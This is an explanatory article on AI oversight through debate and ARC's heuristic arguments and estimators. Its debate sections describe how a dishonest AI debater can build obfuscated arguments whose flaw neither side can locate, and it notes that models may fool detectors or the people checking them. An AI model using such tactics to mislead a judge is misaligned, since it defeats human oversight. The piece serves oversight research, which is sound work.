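# Heuristic arguments as a way to check AI judgments that rest on intuition

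## Why some correct AI judgments are hard to defend in a debate

A heuristic argument is a formal argument that supports an estimate of a quantity without proving it. It uses valid deduction where it can and treats quantities as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation between them. If someone later does, the conclusion can be revised. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, became interested in such arguments because some correct AI answers are hard to check. A trained system can give a right answer for reasons that it picked up from data and cannot state, so anyone who wants to verify the answer has no reasoning to examine.

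The problem is easiest to see in debate, a method of training or overseeing AI systems in which two systems argue over a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. Debate depends on the debaters giving reasons that the judge can check.

### Debate and its recursive form

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the agents train by playing this game against copies of themselves. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treated as something to test in each setting. They illustrated the idea with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but the novice can let a second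 copy of the program reply, watch the two play to the end, and count the score.

Most arguments are structured like trees, in which a claim rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims. A debate follows one path down the tree, and the debaters choose the path. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below 2^300 and how many of those lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob picks a half to dispute, Alice splits it the same way, and after 300 rounds they are disagreeing about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. The judge has only had to do some addition and subtraction and one primality test, without seeing the whole count.

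This works because the judge can settle the last step and Bob can always tell which half is wrong. In the 2018 theory, Bob can tell because the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues showed that, on that assumption, a judge with modest resources can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the question. Real debaters have limited computing power, and the best exact method of counting primes that the paper cites would need roughly 2^150 steps for the example above.

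The paper's one experiment was designed so that its steps could be checked. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. Each debater committed to a label in advance, and the liar could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport their values.

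Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, dropped the assumption of unlimited computing. In their protocol, Alice writes out the whole transcript of a computation of T steps, some of which are questions that call for human judgment. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps however much computing the dishonest one uses, and the number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. (When human answers vary at random, the result also requires that small shifts in those answers not change the outcome much.) In their example, a model reviews the literature on caffeine and learning, and human raters rule only on the one study whose exclusion Bob disputes. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues stated, the method requires a transcript that a patient human could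 in principle have checked from end to end. They listed computations without such a transcript as an open problem.

### Answers that come from many examples

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano had been testing debate by having people argue over physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. In *Debate update* (2020), they worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning through implications step by step or by learning from data and generalising. Debate is designed for step-by-step reasoning, whereas learned heuristics come from data. A learned heuristic is a rule that a system acquired in training and that gives good answers without a stated justification.

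Human experts face this problem too. A physicist may be entitled to 90% confidence in an answer but unable, in any reasonable time, to write an argument that would give a layperson who checks every step the same confidence. The physicist may be relying on a feeling, developed by working through many problems, that one way of setting up the problem is clean and another will get messy. In a debate, the honest side would have to justify that feeling or give the full argument without the shortcut. The same obstacle can arise when the opponent says that the honest argument has a flaw but cannot point to it. Barnes and Christiano allowed for an honest debater who knows that the opponent should be able to show any flaw that exists, but knows this only through "an intuition based on seeing many examples", which the judge cannot use.

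In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes considered whether debaters could argue over the training examples behind an intuition. A heuristic might look reasonable at the outset, do well throughout training, and grow stronger until the system has it as an intuition. In principle, Alice can defend it the same way she defended her count of primes. She states its success rate on each half of the training data, Bob challenges one of the halves, and they continue down to a single example. But a system that uses its memory sensibly will have kept the heuristic and discarded the records of how it did on each example, so neither debater can say where a false success rate goes wrong.

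In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about a similar case, in which a good argument depends on concepts that the judge lacks and that nobody can formalise. In an October 2025 talk, Irving, by then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said that the superintelligent systems he thinks researchers should plan for would have superhuman heuristics in many domains. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a write-up of the talk chiefly by Edmund Lau, gives the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as examples. If he is right, judgments of this kind will be a good part of what people want strong AI systems for.

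### The two-oracle model

Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving modeled this difficulty mathematically in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), using two oracles. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers a question in a single step without showing how. The oracle H represents human judgment. Given a question z, it returns yes, no, or ⊥, which means "I don't know". The oracle D represents the debaters' learned heuristics and also returns one of these three answers. D returns yes or no whenever H does, and also on some questions where H returns ⊥.

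If D could be anything, a judge with access only to H could not check its answers. The model therefore assumes that, for any question z, some procedure made of steps a human can judge reproduces D's answer. The procedure takes about c(|z|) steps, where |z| is the length of the question and c is some function. Humans can therefore always check D, but doing so may take far too many steps to be practical.

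Defending a correct AI judgment can take too many steps even if the human-checkable version is only polynomially longer than the AI's own computation. The extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard conjecture about computers, suggests that it should be only polynomially longer, because an ordinary computer can imitate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, and human judgment is itself a computation. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept this but point out that n^100 is also a polynomial. They suppose that the human-checkable version takes T steps, where T is about the size of the entire dataset used to train a language model, while the model has learned heuristics that do the job in about T^(1/100) steps. A guarantee that the honest debater needs only T log T steps is then useless, because no debater can carry out even T steps.

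The exponent of 100 is exaggerated for effect (the hundredth root of ten trillion is about 1.35), but a much smaller one causes the same problem. If the heuristic route takes a million steps and the checkable route takes the square of that, Alice would have to write out a trillion steps to defend the judgment.

If recursion worked, debate could check much of what a model has learned, because Alice would not have to write out the full argument. She would write only the million-step version, with D's answers filled in. Bob would point to one answer he says is wrong, and Alice would expand only that answer into its own million human-judgeable steps. Bob would then point to one of those steps, and the judge would check it with at most one call to H. Alice would have written two million steps in total. With k levels of t steps each, she would write about k·t steps, while the full expansion would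 take t^k.

The debate fails even at two levels. Alice can build her argument out of questions to which D returns ⊥, answering each one yes or no. Exactly one of her answers may be false, with neither debater able to tell which. Bob then knows that her conclusion is wrong but not which answer to challenge. To be sure of finding the error, he must expand every answer, which again takes the trillion steps.

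### Obfuscated arguments

An argument like Alice's, with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, is an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano's standard example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has managed to find. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, arguing first that there are none below some number X and then that there are none above X. The debater picks X so that each step is about equally likely to be the false one. An honest opponent who could reliably identify the false step would have made substantial progress toward factoring the number.

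In the version with two oracles, Alice splits the candidate factors into a thousand intervals and claims that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false. Bob is certain that she is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. But if he picks an interval at random, he finds a false claim at most one time in 500. His honest opinion about any single interval is therefore that Alice is probably right.

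He can present the quick test and a proof that it is reliable, but Alice can reply that the proof contains an error she cannot locate. Barnes and Christiano did not think this reply would fool anyone for long. A judge can see that checking the proof is far easier than factoring the number, so a failure to find an error is some evidence that the proof is correct. They meant the example as an illustration and were more worried about ordinary subjects.

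Their method for other subjects needs no cryptography. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Together they imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. The debater then supports each assertion in the same way, using a new statement that is as likely to be true as false. This gives four assertions, still with one false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 assertions, any one of which is almost certainly true.

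In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano built trees of this sort for questions about melting icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and they found no easy way to locate the flaw without checking every node. Honest trees for the same kind of problem were also long, with around 30 nodes when less than half complete, and an error in any one of many of those nodes would have made the argument fail. This evidence is only suggestive. Barnes told Filan that the team had constructed and eyeballed a number of such arguments but had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works in general.

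The judge faces a long argument. One debater says the chance of an error is small enough to trust the argument, and the other says it is too large, but neither can point to a specific step that settles the dispute. Spot checks rarely help, because steps in the honest argument always pass and steps in the dishonest one nearly always do. A judge who rejects every argument of this kind will avoid accepting the dishonest ones, but will also reject a correct answer when the debater's only compact reason for it is a learned heuristic.

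Researchers are studying several repairs. Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob set a trap. He multiplies two primes he has chosen, gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the earlier exchange, and exposes her if she claims to know which intervals are empty. Bob must be able to create convincing look-alike problems whose answers he already knows, which is not feasible for some problems built on cryptographic hash functions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) lessens the problem under the assumption that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims do not change the conclusion much. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) quantifies the difficulty. Its protocol catches a wrong answer with probability ρ^(−d), where d is the depth of the recursion and ρ is roughly the number of separate groups of subanswers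 that could each overturn the conclusion. If any one of a thousand subanswers could overturn it, ρ is a thousand, and at two levels the chance of catching a wrong answer is one in a million, the same as the chance of finding one particular leaf among a million by picking at random.

### Between a proof and an assertion

Without one of these repairs, a judge facing a learned judgment must choose between a full human-checkable argument, which is sound but impractical to write, and accepting the debater's claim on trust.

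A useful verifier would need something in between, closer in length to the system's own computation than to the full human version. A procedure that does not share the system's intuitions should be able to check it. It has to be able to support the conclusion that a judgment is probably right, and show the structure that makes it so, because for many learned judgments no stronger conclusion is true. An opponent should be able to change the estimate by raising a consideration that was left out, without having to find the one faulty step among a million.

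The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after he left OpenAI, is the source of the main proposal for such an object: the heuristic argument, together with an algorithm, a heuristic estimator, that reads the argument and returns a best estimate. The write-up of Irving's talk describes the idea in a sentence, as a way to formalise when parts of a computation can count as independent. No human has to be able to read the result, which may be as large as the network it describes. Getting from a learned judgment to a verdict takes several steps:

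1. State the judgment as a quantity that an algorithm can estimate.
2. Write a heuristic argument about that quantity and compute an estimate from it.
3. Choose the estimator, and find out how it fails.
4. Measure how much of the system's behaviour the argument leaves unexplained.
5. Obtain the argument from a trained network, since nobody is going to write it by hand.
6. Test the estimates on networks small enough to allow an independent check.
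7. Check that the particular judgment in dispute came from the mechanism that the argument describes.
8. Put the argument before a debate judge, with an opponent who is free to attack it.

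## Stating the judgment as a quantity that can be estimated

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) requires the input to a heuristic estimator to be a formal expression that defines a real number, so the estimator cannot take a sentence such as "White is better here." A yes-or-no claim can be written as a quantity that equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimate of 0.8 then amounts to a probability of 80%.

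The expression has to determine the value of X precisely, but nobody needs to be able to compute that value. For example, the number of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) below 2^256 is definite, although nobody could count them. Similarly, the rules of chess determine every possible continuation from a given position, and therefore whether White can force a win, even though no computer can follow all the continuations from most positions.

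### Claims about the world and claims about the system

Suppose a trained network judges that White is winning in a chess position s, and nobody can say what the verdict is based on. A debater who wants to defend it can ask the estimator for either of two quantities. The first is W(s), a fact about chess, which equals 1 if White can force a win from s and 0 otherwise. The second is the probability p that the network is right on a random position x from a stated distribution D, meaning that V(x) = W(x), where V(x) is the network's verdict on x.

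An estimate of W(s) would answer the judge's question. The argument behind it would be about pawns, open files and possible defences, so the judge would not have to trust the network. An opponent could lower the estimate by pointing to a defence that the argument left out. But someone has to supply that argument, and a network with only a learned heuristic doesn't have one.

A judge can use an estimate of p to decide how far to trust the network on positions of a certain kind, but the estimate supports the verdict on s only to the extent that s is typical of those positions. If p is 95%, about five verdicts in every hundred are wrong, and a dishonest debater who can recognise the wrong ones can choose to debate one of them.

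Christiano and colleagues were mainly interested in claims about systems. They wanted to use heuristic arguments to reason about neural networks, and did not expect the arguments to capture the kind of reasoning that networks do. This is practical because a network is already formal, whether it judges chess positions or poems. It is a list of numbers and a recipe for doing arithmetic with them. That description does not include the standard of correctness, however. Since p depends on W as well as V, an argument that the network is usually right about chess has to include some facts about chess. Only claims about the networks alone, such as how often two of them agree, can be argued for without facts from outside the system.

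ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) centres on a quantity of this type, the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from a distribution D. Here M is a model, and C is a program that outputs 1 if it classifies the model's output as catastrophic and 0 otherwise. For a debate, one could replace C with a program that recognises wrong verdicts.

The gain over ordinary testing is largest when the event is rare. Suppose C outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million, and someone understands the model well enough to see that the conditions are independent. The probability that all three hold is then 10^−18. Estimating it directly would take about 10^18 random inputs, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

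### Why a good track record is not enough

People usually trust a learned heuristic because it has worked before. That support is inductive, because it generalizes from observed cases to unobserved ones. The heuristic arguments that ARC wants are deductive. They derive how a thing should behave from its definition, without relying on its track record.

ARC illustrates the difference with a function that takes n bits as input. The only available argument suggests that the function's average output is 0, and gives no other information about its structure. Running the function on a hundred inputs then gives 1 every time. An estimator based on sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator, which deduces its answer from the function's structure, should return 100/2^n, because the runs establish only a hundred of the 2^n values and give no reason to revise its estimate for the others.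 With 20-bit inputs, that is about 0.0001. ARC believes that if the function does always return 1, there is a short explanation why, but the mechanistic estimator may not return 1 until someone supplies that explanation.

This would be a foolish way to bet on the next input. Christiano and colleagues agreed in a similar case, a circuit that outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs. They found the thousand results much more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because sampling cannot overlook a key consideration. But they objected that the results show only that something in the circuit makes it output 1, not what that something is. Someone could scramble the circuit's workings beyond recognition without changing the sample results. A short proof that the circuit always outputs 1 would have to reveal the structure responsible, and would also show how to change the circuit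 without losing the property.

They described the contrast in terms of cause and effect. A circuit's definition entails certain structural facts, and those facts make its individual outputs what they are. Sampling means observing the outputs and inferring that some such fact must exist, whereas a deductive estimator works from the definition to the fact and then to the outputs.

A method can be inductive or mechanistic whether or not it uses randomness. A sampler that picks its inputs by a fixed, random-looking formula involves no chance but is still inductive. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at ARC, gives an example of a mechanistic estimate that does use randomness. Score each whole number up to 2^30 as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Both methods can pick m numbers at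 random, factor them and add up their scores. The sampler divides the total by m, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The mechanistic estimator divides it by 2^30, on the assumption that the unchecked scores average zero and are unrelated to the checked ones.

This rule makes debate harder for the honest side. A record of thousands of similar positions, most of them won by White, barely changes a deductive estimate, so the honest debater has to explain from the structure of the network or the game why positions the network represents similarly tend to be won by White.

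The rule also protects the judge from unrepresentative examples. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the weight of inductive evidence depends on how the examples were chosen, while a deductive update depends only on how far each result differs from the previous estimate. If a debater presents a hundred hand-picked successes and the judge treats them as representative, the judge's estimate goes to 1. The mechanistic estimate in ARC's example rises by 100/2^n however the debater picked them. The ARC researcher adds that training has heavily optimised a network's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Good behaviour on the cases that people check may therefore not carry over to the rest.

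A judge can still use a test record, which may be the best evidence available when the test cases are representative and failures are common enough to show up. Christiano and colleagues said that if twin primes stopped turning up beyond some point, people should eventually believe the observations over the heuristic argument that predicts more of them. They expected realistic reasoning to need both observations and deductive arguments, and studied deductive arguments separately because they seemed simpler and researchers had done less to formalise them. Their definition of a heuristic estimator does not rule out sampling. "Deductive" is an extra requirement that they could illustrate but not define, and ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

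### What can be stated formally

To state p, a debater must formally define the inputs and what counts as correct. Boolean circuits are the simplest case, and Christiano and colleagues proposed them as a testing ground. A circuit applies operations such as AND and OR to a string of zeros and ones and outputs a single bit. The quantity to estimate is the fraction of all possible inputs that produce a 1, which depends only on the circuit.

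*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) lists three richer settings: board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple kind of neural network.) In a board game, the rules determine who has won, and D can be the positions that arise when two given programs play each other. In formal mathematics, a proof checker determines whether a network's proposed proof is valid, and a stated procedure can generate the theorems.

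Christiano and colleagues gave an example from simulated physics in which 15 balls move on a frictionless table of one metre by two. Each ball starts at a random point in the left half and moves at one metre per second in a random direction. The quantity to estimate is the probability that most of the balls are in the left half after 20 seconds. The description defines this probability completely, but only for an idealized table. Measurements would be needed to find out how well the result carries over to a real table, with friction and worn cushions.

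Judgments in medicine, law and literature lack a formal standard of correctness, such as a mathematical definition of a sound diagnosis, an unreasonable contract term or a faithful translation. ARC lacks such a standard for its larger aim of training models to behave well. The ARC researcher writes that this aim requires a mathematically well-defined function that scores outputs or states of the world, though the function can be slow and impractical. He says ARC has spent very little time on this problem recently, and he considers it the most neglected part of the agenda.

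A program like C can provide a formal definition. One could train a model to imitate a panel of doctors, and define a correct diagnosis as one that the model classifies as correct. The quantity is then formal, but it measures agreement with the model, which can be wrong where the doctors would be right. ARC acknowledges a worse problem with its own detector, since a model smarter than the detector could find outputs that fool it.

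The inputs are also a problem, because no formula determines which patients come to a clinic. The ARC researcher notes that deduction can't reveal how often people ask a chatbot for homework help and how often for relationship advice, so someone has to count. Because nobody has optimised the world to fool its observers, he is willing to learn about the inputs from samples, as long as the account of the model itself is mechanistic.

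In the simplest version, each input is a single number from a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre. One uses T samples to estimate the centre, then deductively works out the model's average behaviour over the fitted curve. The expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as it does when one runs all T samples through the model and averages the results, but it is smaller by a constant factor. The method requires some prior idea of the family of distributions the inputs come from, which is hard to specify for patients or legal disputes. ARC has done little concrete work on this problem, and Wu and colleagues list input distributions known only through data as a key open challenge.

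### A conjecture about chess

Wu and colleagues also made a much more ambitious conjecture, that when everything is formal, any method of estimating a quantity has a mechanistic counterpart that does at least as well, given access to the training history, or other selection process, behind any parameters involved. This is a broad form of ARC's matching sampling principle, which concerns random sampling. If they are right, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and from the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies.

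They rightly called the conjecture bold. Playing ten thousand games would give the win rate to within about half a percentage point, and the deduction would have to be at least as accurate with the same amount of computing. It would have to cover even facts like the relative value of a queen and a pawn, which ARC had earlier listed among regularities that may have no explanation except that training had tuned the network's weights to an average.

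The intuition behind the conjecture is that checking things blindly should never be better than choosing carefully what to check. Wu and colleagues report results for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They name trained networks as another key challenge, and they did not test the conjecture on chess.

A claim about the win rate is a fully formal claim about systems, because the rules, the two networks' weights and the method for making any random choices completely determine the win rate. Unlike p, the win rate does not refer to perfect play. This makes it less useful to a judge ruling on a particular position, because one network can beat another nine times in ten and still misjudge that position.

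### Formalising part of a judgment

It may be possible to formalise part of a judgment even if the whole is too vague or opaque. The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's research fund, has asked for work on a model that would allow this. It suggests that future methods for studying the inside of a network may give a high-level picture of what the network does without fully explaining its subprocesses. One could model this partial understanding as a small circuit that calls heuristic functions. People could read the circuit, but each function would remain a black box, much like the oracle D in the two-oracle model.

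The model is a research problem and not yet a method. Complexity theorists have used the same framing successfully in differential privacy (releasing statistics without exposing individuals) and in work on statistical fairness. The Alignment Project asks which settings in AI safety fit the framing. It also asks whether known results on how hard it is to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves) would still hold, since most encryption needs large circuits. It lists formalising heuristic arguments as a separate problem.

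A chess program shows how the division could work. The small circuit lists White's moves and Black's replies to each, calls an opaque function h to score every resulting position, and assumes that each side picks its best move. We can prove without understanding h that if its scores are never off by more than some amount ε, the circuit's final score isn't either, because taking a maximum or a minimum cannot enlarge the largest error.

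The same division could help when the whole judgment is hard to state formally. Suppose a system recommends surgery only if three opaque functions, which read a scan, a blood test and a patient's history, all report disease. Each function wrongly reports disease in 2% of healthy patients. If the errors are independent, the system recommends needless surgery for eight healthy patients in a million. If all three functions make their errors on the same patients, the rate is 20,000 in a million. An opponent who suspects that all three are responding to the patient's age can argue that specific point, and the judge can follow the argument without knowing how any of the functions works. The judge would still need a definition of "healthy", which a later biopsy might supply, and a source for the 2% figure. That figure could come from counting errors on past patients, which is inductive support again,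 or from a further argument about what happens inside each function.

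## Writing a heuristic argument and computing an estimate from it

In the surgery example, the rate of needless surgery depends heavily on whether the three functions make their errors independently. Estimating that rate before anyone has studied the errors requires a default assumption. Christiano and colleagues use the presumption of independence. Until someone points out a relation between X and Y, they estimate the mean of XY as the mean of X times the mean of Y. For two events, this means estimating the probability that both happen by multiplying their probabilities.

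The blog post *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* gives a small example. Half of all whole numbers are even and a third are multiples of 3. Multiplying these proportions gives a sixth, which is the correct proportion of numbers that are both. But a sixth of all whole numbers are multiples of 6 and a quarter are multiples of 4, and multiplying these gives 1/24, while the correct proportion of numbers that are both is 1/12. The estimate is too low because every multiple of 6 is even, and half of the even numbers are multiples of 4.

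Number theorists have long reasoned this way. The mathematician Terence Tao stated two versions of the rule in a 2012 blog post, which Christiano and colleagues take as their starting point. His basic heuristic is to treat events as independent if there is no obvious reason for them to be strongly correlated. His advanced heuristic is for events that are obviously correlated but not suspected of any further correlation, and it treats them as independent given the cause of the obvious one. In the example, the cause is that multiples of 6 and multiples of 4 are all even. Among even numbers, a third are multiples of 6 and half are multiples of 4, so the estimate is that a sixth are multiples of both. That is a twelfth of all numbers, which is correct.

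Christiano and colleagues kept these heuristics but wanted a version precise enough for a program to apply, because in Tao's version a person has to decide what counts as an obvious reason.

### Counting twin primes

Their main example, also one of Tao's, is the number of twin primes up to some large number N. Nobody has proved the twin prime conjecture, which is that there are infinitely many twin primes.

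The prime number theorem gives the probability that a random number up to N is prime as roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N equal to a million, that is about one in 14. If x is a random number up to N, then x and x + 2 each have roughly this probability of being prime, but nobody knows how to calculate the probability that both are. Presuming independence gives 1/ln² N. There are N choices of x, so the estimate is N/ln² N pairs of twin primes, which grows without limit as N grows. If the pairs are also independent of each other, there are infinitely many twin primes with probability 1.

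Every step except the two presumptions of independence is ordinary deduction. Christiano and colleagues also derive the figure of 1/ln x heuristically. A number is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and a prime p divides one in every p numbers. They treat divisibility by each smaller prime as independent, which gives an equation whose solution is approximately 1/ln x.

The estimate needs a correction because x and x + 2 are related. They are either both odd or both even, so the chance that neither is even is 1/2, whereas independence gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The estimate should therefore double. For 3, independence gives a 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 chance that it divides neither number. The true chance is 1/3, because two of the three possible remainders of x are ruled out, so the estimate should be multiplied by 3/4. The factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and it gets closer to 1 for larger primes.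 Together, these corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32.

G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood first derived the corrected formula using the circle method. According to the American Mathematical Society's *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?*, their derivation was not at all rigorous but very convincing, and Lord Cherwell suggested a more elementary probabilistic one just after the Second World War. Adding up 1/ln² x for every x below a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs without the correction and about 8,250 with it, which is close to the actual count of 8,169.

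### Chance and defeasibility

An estimate like this can be wrong by chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the uncorrected method gives each x about a 1% probability of starting a twin prime pair, so it predicts about one pair. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. The correction raises the prediction to about 1.6 pairs. If the pairs were scattered at random, four or more would occur roughly 7% of the time, so the result is a little surprising but no reason to doubt the method.

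A heuristic estimate can also be wrong because someone has overlooked a relation. If we apply the same method to consecutive numbers, x and x + 1, each is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so we again estimate N/ln² N pairs and conclude that there are infinitely many with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The factor for the prime 2, which doubled the estimate for twin primes, is zero here.

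The probabilities in a heuristic argument do not include this second source of uncertainty, which Christiano and colleagues call defeasibility. The figure of 1 for consecutive primes accounted for chance in how the primes are distributed, given the relations noticed so far, but not for the possibility that someone would notice another relation. A judge who receives an estimate of 99.9% should likewise assume that it leaves out the possibility of someone noticing something new.

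The equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ shows how an estimate can change as people notice more. Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is that the equation has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Heuristically, the expected number of solutions in which a is the larger number on the left is roughly proportional to 1/aⁿ⁻², because large nth powers are rare. For n = 4, adding this up over all values of a gives a 2.8% chance that there is any solution. Christiano and colleagues then revised the figure several times:

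| Consideration added | Estimated chance of a solution for n = 4 |
|---|---|
| None beyond the rarity of fourth powers | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution through by a whole number gives another, so solutions for different values of a are not independent | 1.4% |
| Within the range where a match could occur, both kinds of number are more common near the bottom | 1.7% |
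| Fourth powers always leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

One line of arithmetic rules out a = 6. The only fourth power that could equal 6⁴ + b⁴ is 7⁴, and 7⁴ − 6⁴ is 1,105, which is not a fourth power because it lies between 5⁴ and 6⁴. Checking a modest number of other cases raises the probability that there are no solutions to 99.99%, because most of the initial 2.8% came from small values of a.

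For n = 3, the expected number of solutions grows without limit, though very slowly, so the same argument gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. The expected number with a and b up to a million is about three, but there are none. Chance alone would produce that result about 5% of the time. The explanation is an algebraic formula that turns any solution into a larger one. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0.

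Revisions this large are unusual. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴, so a search that stopped at 100,000 would have found none and supported the conjecture.

A mathematical statement is already either true or false, so what it means to give it a probability is a philosophical question. Gowers (2023) argues in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* that when mathematicians do this, they are referring less to whether the statement is true than to whether there is likely to be a reason for it. This is closer to uncertainty from defeasibility, which depends on reasons nobody has found yet, than to the 2.8% in the table.

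### From arguments to an estimator

A proof verifier is a program that takes a formal statement and a purported proof, and reports whether it proves the statement, disproves it or does neither. By analogy, Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a formal expression for a quantity X and a set of heuristic arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns its best estimate of X, a number written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ).

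The estimator returns a number even if it has no arguments, whereas a verifier has nothing to report without a valid proof. The estimator takes a set of arguments because a later argument can change the estimate that earlier ones supported. If Alice gives a reason to think a claim is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false, the estimator has to produce one number that accounts for both. A verifier never has to weigh one proof against another, because a single valid proof settles the question.

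Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. The task is to estimate the sum of their sixth digits after the decimal point. With no information about a digit, the best guess is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the initial estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. An argument can also give partial information, such as that the digit for √101 is 5, 6, 7 or 8. The best guess for that digit is then 6.5, which raises the initial estimate from 90 to 92.

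The estimator does not look for arguments itself. If nobody supplies the digit of √101, the estimate for that digit stays at 4.5, although a calculator would find it at once. This makes the idea suitable for checking a stronger system, because the stronger system, or the training process that produced it, has to supply the arguments and the estimator only has to process them. Jenner (2022), a researcher who did not work on the proposal, summarises it in *ARC paper* and places heuristic arguments between interpretability, which tries to make networks understandable to people, and formal verification. Heuristic arguments have to be checkable by a machine, unlike the results of interpretability, and they may be much easier to find than proofs.

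Combining arguments can be difficult. Christiano and colleagues give an example that amounts to a map of towns joined by one-way roads, each with a number attached. The quantity to estimate is a sum over all round trips that visit each town once, where each trip contributes the product of the numbers on its roads. A crude estimate uses only the average number over all roads. One argument improves on it using the roads leading out of each town, and another using the roads leading in. The two estimates can be very different and even have opposite signs.

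When all the numbers are positive, one can combine the two arguments by presuming that they describe independent effects. This did better than either argument alone on many kinds of random map, but worse than the crude estimate on maps where a few roads had very large numbers. The error came from another overlooked relation. The calculation models drawing roads at random, where roads with larger numbers are more likely to come up. If the same road comes up twice, the draw cannot have exactly one road out of every town or exactly one road into every town, so the two conditions tend to fail together. Correcting for repeated draws gave estimates that were typically much better than those from either argument alone.

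### Six properties of a good estimator

The definition allows very bad estimators, such as one that returns the midpoint between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound that anyone has proved for X. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody has proved anything more about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are then each 0 or 1, so the midpoint estimator returns 1/2 for all four. But exactly one of the products must be 1, so the products add up to 1, while the estimates add up to 2.

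Christiano and colleagues listed six properties to rule out such estimators. The square-root digits can illustrate most of them.

1. The estimate of a constant is that constant. For example, the estimate of 2 is 2. (The estimate of 2 × 2 need not be 4 until an argument does the multiplication.)
2. Estimates are linear, meaning that the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. Twenty digits with estimates of 4.5 each must have a sum with an estimate of 90.
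3. The estimator respects proofs. If someone can prove that X is at least 0, they can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. Once it has such an argument about the square of a real number, it can't return −2 for that square.
4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference. A proof about the digit of √101 leaves the estimate for the digit of √102 at 4.5.
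5. Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference. Giving the estimator the proof about √101 twice leaves the total at 90.5.
6. The estimator presumes independence. If no argument gives a reason to think that two digits are related, the estimate of their product is 4.5 × 4.5, or 20.25.

The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, because nobody has defined precisely when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related. Even so, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They also did not think the six would guarantee a reasonable estimator, since one has to reject spurious arguments as well.

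They did not require each new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because a valid argument can move the estimate further away by chance. For example, the proof about √101 raised the estimate from 90 to 90.5, although the true sum is 78.

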